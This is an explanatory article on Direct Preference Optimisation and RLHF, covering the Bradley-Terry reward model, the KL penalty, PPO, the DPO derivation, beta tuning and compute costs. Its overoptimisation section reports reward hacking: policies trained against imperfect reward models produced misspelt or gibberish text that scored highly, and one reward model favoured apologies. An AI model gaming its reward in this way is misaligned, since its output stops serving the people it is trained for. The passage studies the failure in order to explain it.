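# Direct Preference Optimisation as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its use in InternVL2.5-8B-MPO

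## Training language models on human preferences with reinforcement learning

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of which responses are better. Each training example contains two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one a judge preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established way of using such judgements. DPO starts from the same mathematical objective as RLHF but solves it more directly, so it is hard to understand without first understanding RLHF.

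RLHF grew out of work on simulated robots and Atari games, and researchers at OpenAI adapted it to language models from 2019 onwards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its best-known early success, in which OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the others, which include training on example responses and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

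### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before position $t$. In reinforcement learning, the policy $\pi$ is whatever chooses the actions. In this setting it is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

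A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Two hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which a computer would round to zero if it stored it as a 32-bit number. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the same response then has a log-probability of about −139, which is easy to store. Logarithms also turn ratios into differences, which is useful because RLHF and DPO both compare the probabilities that two models give to the same response.

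The raw probability of a response is a poor guide to its quality, because each additional token multiplies it by a number no greater than one, so long answers are improbable however good they are. The log-ratio, which is the response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under a fixed reference model, removes much of this effect. A positive log-ratio means that training has made the response more likely.

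### From example responses to preference pairs

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is often different from answering a question. Lambert gives the example of Meta's large pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about an international convention on plant varieties.

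The first stage of RLHF is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the log-probability of each token in those responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for the labelling work and used roughly 13,000 training prompts at this stage.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out a weakness of imitation. The SFT loss doesn't distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless one, such as the choice of one synonym over another. It penalises any departure from the example according to the probabilities the model assigns. A person comparing two responses does make that distinction, and comparing is usually much less work than writing an example answer.

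In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked labellers to give responses numerical scores, then switched to comparisons. Two competent labellers often used the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as labellers got used to the model's changing output. Choosing the best of several responses doesn't require labellers to share a scale.

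Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ preference pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). The data are noisy, and labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

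### Fitting a reward model

The second stage uses the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number as a score. To build it, developers usually replace the SFT model's final layer, which produces token probabilities, with a small layer that has one output.

Nobody has told this network what the right scores are. All it has is pairs, and something must connect scores to choices. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of one response winning depends only on the gap between the scores:

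$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. The assumption therefore allows for disagreement between labellers, which is common. It also requires every response to a prompt to be scored on a single scale, which real preferences may not fit.

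Training then picks the reward model's parameters, written $\phi$, so that the labellers' actual choices come out as probable as possible. In the form of a loss to minimise, averaged over the dataset $D$ of pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the reward model scores the preferred response two points above the other, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it scores the preferred response two points below, the loss is about 2.13. The pairs that the reward model currently ranks wrongly therefore have the most influence on its training.

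The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the labellers' own example responses averaged zero. The derivation of DPO relies on the fact that only score differences affect the loss.

To test how well reward models predict human preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups in the training data. That is close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other, so there was little room for improvement on familiar kinds of response, though the scores may be less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

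### Maximising reward without drifting too far

The third stage trains the policy to produce responses with high scores. It starts from the SFT model and keeps a frozen copy of that model as the reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

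The first part is the average score of the policy's own responses (here $D$ supplies only the prompts). The second penalises the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. This divergence equals the average log-ratio over responses that the policy generates, and it is zero when the two models are identical. In practice, the trainer subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio from each response's score.

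The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model, so a larger $\beta$ keeps it closer to where it began. If the policy becomes ten times as likely as the reference model to give a certain response, the log-ratio is about 2.3. That response then loses 0.23 points of reward with $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries of news articles, and 0.07 points with $\beta$ at 0.03, their value for Reddit posts.

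The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to a limited range of text. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts using penalties of different strengths, then asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by people. A little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

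A heavily optimised policy learned to write summaries in a style that the reward model scored highly but people did not like at all. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with "pls". The same misspelt phrases appeared in its summaries of posts about quite different problems.

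Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty entirely. Their reward in this experiment was a positive-sentiment classifier they had trained on Amazon reviews, without human preferences, but the result was the same kind of failure. The policy answered every prompt with nearly the same string of gibberish, including the words "flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the classifier rated the output 99.97% positive.

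*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) explains why RLHF is prone to this. As the policy changes during training, the reward model has to score new samples, some of which are unlike anything in its own training data. It can score these far too high, and optimisation then pushes the policy towards them. The over-rewarded responses can look normal. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which a casual reader might see as merely polite.

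The penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer, because that would move it far from a reference model that gives many different answers.

The KL penalty is a cruder safeguard than its formula suggests, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a separate "gold" reward model in place of a human judge. At any given KL distance from the starting model, adding the penalty raised the score from the imperfect reward model but did not measurably improve the gold score. This suggests that the penalty can stop the policy before it moves far enough for the gold score to fall, but does not produce a better policy at the same distance.

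### One training step of PPO

Ordinary gradient methods can't maximise this objective directly, because they would need to calculate how a small change in the policy's parameters alters the score, and they can't differentiate through the policy's choice of discrete tokens. Reinforcement learning instead samples responses from the policy, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely.

Classic RLHF trains the policy with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and video games. In each training step, the current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. The reward model scores each finished response, and the trainer subtracts the KL penalty, which InstructGPT applies at each token.

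A score means little until there is something to compare it with. A response that earns 1.4 points is a success on a hard prompt and a disappointment on an easy one. PPO therefore uses another network, the value network, to estimate from the prompt and the tokens so far what total reward to expect. If the estimate was 0.9 and the outcome was 1.4, the advantage is roughly +0.5, and the update should make those tokens more likely. A negative advantage calls for the opposite. (The full calculation assigns an advantage to each token, using the value estimates along the way.)

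Sampling is expensive, so PPO makes several passes over the same batch before it discards it. This is risky, since the policy changes with every pass while the samples stay as they were. PPO's remedy is to clip the update. For each token it computes the ratio $\rho_t$ of the token's probability now to its probability when the batch was sampled, and it maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

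where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Once the probability of a good token has risen by 20%, raising it further brings no additional gain on this batch. The minimum ensures that a change in the wrong direction still counts in full. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

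Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy using a probability ratio. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy from a slightly earlier version of itself, while the KL penalty limits its drift from the frozen reference model over the whole run. Runs can be long; Ziegler and colleagues used two million sampled responses in a typical one.

### Four networks in memory

All this requires at least four networks at once, which *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists as follows.

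| Network | Job | During PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | In training |
| Value network | Estimates the reward to expect | In training |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses | Frozen |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | Frozen |

The value network is usually initialised as a copy of the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues kept its parameters separate from the policy's because updates to a shared network could damage the policy early in training.

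A network in training needs far more memory than a frozen one because the optimiser stores several extra numbers for every parameter. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the memory needed at 18 bytes per parameter for a network in training and 2 for a frozen one. Four networks of 7 billion parameters each, two in training and two frozen, would therefore need about 280 gigabytes, not counting the memory needed to generate and process text. Developers can save memory by making some of the networks smaller. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with their 175-billion-parameter policy.

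### The question behind DPO

The reward model's only information about human preferences comes from the preference pairs. RLHF fits a scoring function to these pairs, then uses it to train a policy, which takes a lot of sampling and careful tuning. DPO, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model and reinforcement learning, and trains the policy directly on the pairs with one supervised loss. It still aims at the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, though the equivalence is exact only under assumptions that include the Bradley-Terry model.

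InternVL2.5-8B-MPO, a December 2024 model that takes images and text as input and outputs text, is a well-documented example of DPO in use. The InternVL team combined DPO with two other losses and built the preference pairs automatically instead of asking people to compare responses.

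## How DPO derives a loss from the likelihood ratio

RLHF fits a reward model to preference pairs and then searches for the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. In theory, a single formula gives the exact optimal policy for any reward function. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that formula to give the reward in terms of the policy, then substituted it into the loss that RLHF uses to train a reward model. This produces a loss on the policy itself. The loss depends on the policy only through likelihood ratios, each of which is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model.

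### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward function $r(x,y)$. Let $h_\pi(x,y)$ stand for a response's log-ratio, $\log\pi(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The aim is to choose the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ that maximise the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,h_\pi(x,y)$$

over the responses that $\pi$ generates. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, the two terms then merge into one:

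$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

This has almost the form of a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator. The difference is that the values in the denominator do not add up to 1 across all responses, so they are not probabilities. Dividing each of them by their total, $Z(x)$, solves this:

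$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'}\exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*] - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, the reference model and the reward function, so the policy does not affect it. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues took this result from earlier work on reinforcement learning.

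In words, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The table gives the best policy for three values of $\beta$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 10 | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
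|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |

When $\beta$ is 1, a policy identical to the reference model has an average reward of 1.1 and no penalty. A policy that always answers B has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.2, so its reward minus penalty is 0.8. The best policy gives B 59% of the probability, and its average reward minus penalty is 1.33.

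Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the same formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero. This proof makes it easier to see why the formula has this form. At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every response, and in the example it is 1.33 for A, B and C. If B had a higher value than A, moving a little probability from A to B would increase the objective.

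The formula reweights the reference model's probabilities, so no reward can raise the probability of a response above zero if the reference model gives it zero probability. In principle this isn't a restriction, because language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, but Zhao points out that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small.

### The sum over all responses

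Even with a trained reward model, applying the formula directly instead of using reinforcement learning is impractical because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens, and the sum also includes responses of every other length.

$Z(x)$ is hard to estimate by sampling. It is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over responses from the reference model, so a developer could sample a few thousand responses and average over those. But with $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that scores one point higher than another counts about 22,000 times as much, so the average may depend mostly on rare, very high-scoring responses that the sample is likely to miss. Rafailov and colleagues say the formula is hard to use because estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation.

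The formula gives the probability of a complete response, while a language model needs a probability for each next token. Even if we knew $Z(x)$ exactly, we would still have to train a network to generate text with those probabilities.

### Turning the formula around

DPO uses the formula in the opposite direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

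This rearrangement is exact. In the three-response example with $\beta$ at 1, the best policy raises the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.587, a log-ratio of 0.67. Adding $\log Z(x)$, which is 1.33, recovers B's reward of 2.

The intractable sum is still there, but it now sits in a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain $\beta \log Z(x)$, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

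$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_w) - \beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy for whatever reward function lies behind the labellers' choices. Nobody knows that policy, just as nobody knows the true reward function in RLHF. But the pairs are available, and training can look for the policy that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Replacing $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, gives the DPO loss, in which $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio of $\pi_\theta$:

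$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

This is the reward-model loss from RLHF with one substitution. Where RLHF has the output of a separate network, $r_\phi(x,y)$, DPO has

$$\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

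Rafailov and colleagues call this the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. The policy therefore also serves as a reward model, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

Unlike the RLHF objective, the DPO loss averages over responses already in the dataset, so training doesn't require sampling new ones. The policy only has to assign probabilities to these responses. The probabilities are differentiable functions of the policy's parameters, so ordinary gradient methods can minimise the loss.

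The same cancellation works for full rankings, such as those that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response overall, then of the best of those left, and so on. Every response in the ranking answers the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels in the probability of each choice. Rafailov and colleagues derive the corresponding loss in an appendix.

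### Rewards that differ only by prompt

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ can disappear because neither the preferences nor the best policy depends on it.

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$ for some function $f$. Adding five points to every possible answer to one question, and subtracting two from every answer to another, gives an equivalent reward function. They prove two lemmas about such functions:

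- Equivalent reward functions give the same preference probabilities, because $f(x)$ cancels in every comparison.
- Equivalent reward functions have the same best policy. Adding $f(x)$ multiplies every term $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ by the same factor, $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. It multiplies $Z(x)$ by that factor too, so the ratio stays the same.

Preference data can therefore never reveal $f(x)$, and the policy never needs it. Any member of the right class of equivalent rewards will do.

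Theorem 1 of the DPO paper shows that if the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, and $\beta$ is positive, then every class contains a reward function of the form $\beta\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ for some policy $\pi$. The implicit reward can therefore represent every class, so replacing a separate reward model with a log-ratio does not rule out any preferences. The proof takes any reward in the class and subtracts $\beta\log Z(x)$. That quantity depends only on the prompt, so the result stays in the class, and the rearranged formula shows that it has the required form.

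In the example with $\beta$ at 1, the rewards for A, B and C were 1, 2 and 0. Subtracting 1.33 from each gives −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33, which are the log-ratios of the best policy. Each class contains only one reward function of this form, because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1. Adding a constant to all three log-ratios would multiply the probabilities by the same factor, so they would no longer sum to 1. DPO therefore doesn't need a separate step to set the zero point of the reward, which InstructGPT's developers had to set by hand.

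The theorem supports the claim that DPO and RLHF have the same target. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, fitting the implicit reward to them is the same problem as fitting an unrestricted reward function and then finding the best policy for it. But the derivation assumes the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. A real network has a fixed number of parameters and can't represent every distribution, so the equivalence may fail in practice.

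### A worked example

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred response in a pair a log-probability of −40 and the dispreferred response −38. The policy is identical to the reference model when training begins, so both log-ratios are zero, and so are both implicit rewards. The loss is therefore $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2$, or about 0.693. Every pair starts at this loss, regardless of $\beta$ or the quality of the reference model.

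Suppose that after some training the policy gives the preferred response −38 and the dispreferred one −41.

| | Preferred | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability, policy after training | −38 | −41 |
| Log-ratio | +2 | −3 |
| Implicit reward (β = 0.1) | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The margin, which is the difference between the implicit rewards, is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. The loss on the pair has fallen to $-\log\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.474. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 0.5 means a 62% chance that a labeller would choose the preferred response.

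That is a modest prediction for a large change in the policy. Under the reference model, the dispreferred response was 7.4 times as probable as the preferred one, but under the policy the preferred response is now 20 times as probable as the other. Zhao describes the quantity that $\beta$ multiplies as a change in log-odds relative to the reference model. Here the log-odds of the preferred response rose from −2 to +3, and multiplying that change of 5 by $\beta = 0.1$ gives the margin of 0.5.

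Because the loss depends on how much each response's log-probability has changed from the reference model, a policy can order a pair correctly by implicit reward and still give the dispreferred response the higher probability. If training had stopped with log-probabilities of −39 for the preferred response and −38.5 for the dispreferred one, the implicit rewards would have been in the right order, at 0.1 and −0.05, but the policy would still have given the dispreferred response about 1.6 times the probability of the preferred one.

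This gap is common in real models. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with $\beta$ at 0.1 and tested it on pairs held back from training. The implicit reward ranked 71.8% of them correctly, but the policy's own probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly, up from 43.5% before training. High accuracy on the implicit reward therefore does not guarantee that the model is more likely to write the preferred response than the dispreferred one. The low figure need not mean that the model writes badly, since ranking by raw probability favours short responses whatever their quality.

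The loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-probabilities of −43 and −46 would give the same margin of 0.5, although both responses would be less likely than at the start.

### What each training step changes

The gradient of the loss shows how an update affects the two responses:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

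(An appendix to the DPO paper prints the weight with its sign reversed. The version here follows the main text.)

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. Each DPO update therefore follows $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, the direction that supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response would take, together with the opposite of the corresponding direction for the dispreferred response. This pushes the likelihood of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred response down.

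The weight scales the gradient. It equals the probability, according to the current implicit rewards, that a labeller would have chosen the rejected response. In the worked example, it starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.378 when the margin reaches 0.5.

| Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

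As in reward-model training, pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly have the most influence, while pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost none.

The weight is also the only place where the reference model enters the gradient, because the reference model's log-probabilities are constants and their gradients are zero. Without the weight, the update would not depend on the reference model and would push the log-probabilities of the two responses apart equally strongly, however far apart they already were.

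Rafailov and colleagues tried this unweighted version, known as unlikelihood training. Its responses on summarisation and dialogue were so meaningless that they left the method out of their main comparisons for those tasks. For one Reddit post, the model's summary consisted almost entirely of the word "when".

A likely reason for the collapse is that log-probabilities have no lower limit, so unweighted training can keep reducing its loss by making dispreferred responses ever less likely. This can damage the model's ability to write anything. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, also trained models with a constant weight. Those runs were less stable than any run with a normal DPO weight, but had some of the lowest ranking losses on held-out pairs. Removing the weight therefore doesn't always ruin a model, and the outcome probably depends on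 the learning rate and the length of training.

### What beta does

In RLHF, $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. In the DPO loss, which has no separate KL penalty, $\beta$ determines how far the policy must move to achieve a given margin.

For the implicit rewards to predict a labeller's choice with 90% confidence, the margin has to be about 2.2. This requires a gap between the two log-ratios of 4.4 with $\beta$ at 0.5, 22 with $\beta$ at 0.1, and 220 with $\beta$ at 0.01. When $\beta$ is small, the weight therefore stays near one half until the policy has changed a lot, so training keeps widening the gap, whereas a small change is enough to bring the weight close to zero when $\beta$ is large.

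Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, without much tuning. Liu and colleagues later tested a range of values on two 7-billion-parameter models. They scored the results with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own answers.

| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
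| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate text |

The best values of $\beta$ were five to ten times smaller than the common default of 0.1, but close to values at which the model failed. Halving $\beta$ from its best value left the Tulu model worse than before DPO, and halving it again made the model degenerate. The share of held-out pairs that the policy's probabilities ranked correctly rose steadily as $\beta$ fell, reaching 70.4% for Mistral at 0.005. The policy was therefore learning the preferences more thoroughly even at settings where its writing had begun to get worse.

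These results fit the usual description of $\beta$ as a restraint on the policy. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes it in almost the opposite way, as controlling how strongly training encourages the policy to move away from the reference model. This is also partly true, because $\beta$ is also a factor in the gradient. At the start of training, when every weight is 0.5, halving $\beta$ halves the gradient.

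Kruzhilov separated the two effects by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at several values of $\beta$ with the same learning rate. He used plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale the updates. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the policy ended at a KL divergence of 0.54 per token from the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.002, it moved further, to 0.83, as the usual description predicts. But with $\beta$ at 0.0005, it barely moved, because the updates were too weak. Optimisers such as AdamW, which adjust step sizes automatically, hide much of this effect, though Kruzhilov found that it returned when $\beta$ was very small.

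A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move far but does not ensure that it will. Anyone changing $\beta$ may need to change the learning rate too.

The loss is unreliable for comparing runs with different values of $\beta$, because it depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the gap between the log-ratios. A large $\beta$ with a small gap can give the same loss as a small $\beta$ with a large gap. Kruzhilov trained one model with $\beta$ at 0.01 and another with $\beta$ at 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one model had moved about three times as far from the reference model in KL divergence, and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates differed by about 14 percentage points. To choose between values of $\beta$, a developer has to compare the models' outputs or measure the KL divergence.

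### The algorithm

A complete DPO run has four steps:

1. Collect preference pairs. Ideally, the SFT model writes both responses to each prompt, and a judge marks the better one.
2. Freeze a copy of the SFT model as the reference, and use it to compute the log-probability of both responses in every pair.
3. For each batch of pairs, compute the same log-probabilities under the policy. Subtract the reference values to get the log-ratios, multiply by $\beta$, and take the difference to get each pair's margin $m$.
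4. Average $-\log\sigma(m)$ over the batch, update the policy by gradient descent, and go on to the next batch.

Developers often use existing preference pairs whose responses came from another model. If the SFT model that generated the responses is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference. This makes the reference model more like the unknown model that generated the data.

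The loss takes only a few lines of code. Hugging Face's open-source *DPO Trainer* needs little more than a model and a dataset of prompts with chosen and rejected responses. If the user doesn't supply a reference model, the trainer uses the initial policy as the reference. During training it logs the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the average margin between them, and how often the chosen reward is higher.

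Step 2 needs to happen only once, because the reference model is frozen and the responses are fixed, so the log-probabilities never change. A trainer can compute them in advance, store two numbers for each pair, and remove the reference model from memory before training begins. Hugging Face offers this as an option, but not for streaming datasets or for runs that update the reference model during training.

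## Why DPO is seen as more stable than reinforcement learning

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight", and later accounts often repeat these points together. For example, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that avoiding repeated rounds of reinforcement learning both cuts computation and improves stability. But these are separate claims, and a method can be simple to run and train smoothly yet still produce a worse model. There is strong evidence that DPO is simpler and needs less computation than PPO, reasonable evidence that it avoids some causes of instability, and much weaker evidence that it gives better results.

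### What DPO leaves out

DPO skips the writing of responses during training, and it needs only two of PPO's four networks, the policy and the reference model.

The number of settings shows how much simpler this is. For the PPO runs in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), the researchers had to choose:

- separate learning rates for the policy and the value network
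- a batch size, and the number of smaller batches to split it into
- a sampling temperature, a maximum response length, and a limit on how many candidate tokens to sample from at each position
- two parameters for estimating advantages
- a KL coefficient and a cap on reward scores

Reinforcement learning required training a reward model first. For DPO, the settings to choose were the learning rate, $\beta$, the batch size and the number of epochs (passes through the dataset).

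Writing responses is slow because a language model must finish each token before starting the next, so a 500-token response takes about 500 passes through the network. DPO only computes the probabilities of existing responses, which takes one pass per response because the network already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel.

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the computation involved in training. If a forward pass takes one unit per token, a backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about two, so an SFT update takes three. DPO takes four, because the reference model also has to process each response. PPO takes about ten if all four networks are the same size and the trainer goes over each batch once. Generating the response takes one unit, assessing it with the other three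 networks takes three, and updating the policy and value networks takes six. The difference in running time can be larger than the difference in computation, because generating responses is slow and sequential.

DPO also needs less memory than PPO. With 7-billion-parameter networks, the estimate that gave 280 gigabytes for PPO gives 140 for DPO. If the trainer computes the reference log-probabilities in advance, the estimate for DPO falls to 126 gigabytes, the same as for SFT.

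### Measured costs

*ReDiPPO* (2026) reports how much time PPO spends on the parts that DPO omits, using two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained on mathematics. Generating responses took 56% of PPO's running time for one model and 62% for the other. The value network added 27% and 21%, respectively, to the running time of a similar algorithm that doesn't use one.

In the experiments of *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), updating the value network took 151 seconds, almost as long as the 160 seconds for updating the policy. Freezing the value network cut the time for a full step from 582 seconds to 421 and saved 9.4 gigabytes of memory on each GPU. This only works if a developer already has a good value network, and training the one used in these experiments took about 900 GPU-hours. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) describes a variant with a frozen value network and no separate reward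 model. It needed 27.5 gigabytes per GPU, compared with 41.4 for standard PPO.

Those experiments compare versions of reinforcement learning with each other. *TUR-DPO* (2026) compares DPO directly with PPO, reporting the time each took to reach a 65% win rate on a dialogue task using eight A100 GPUs. DPO took 48 GPU-hours and PPO took 67, or 40% more. These figures need some caution because the paper's calculated carbon emissions for the two runs are twice what its stated hours and power use imply.

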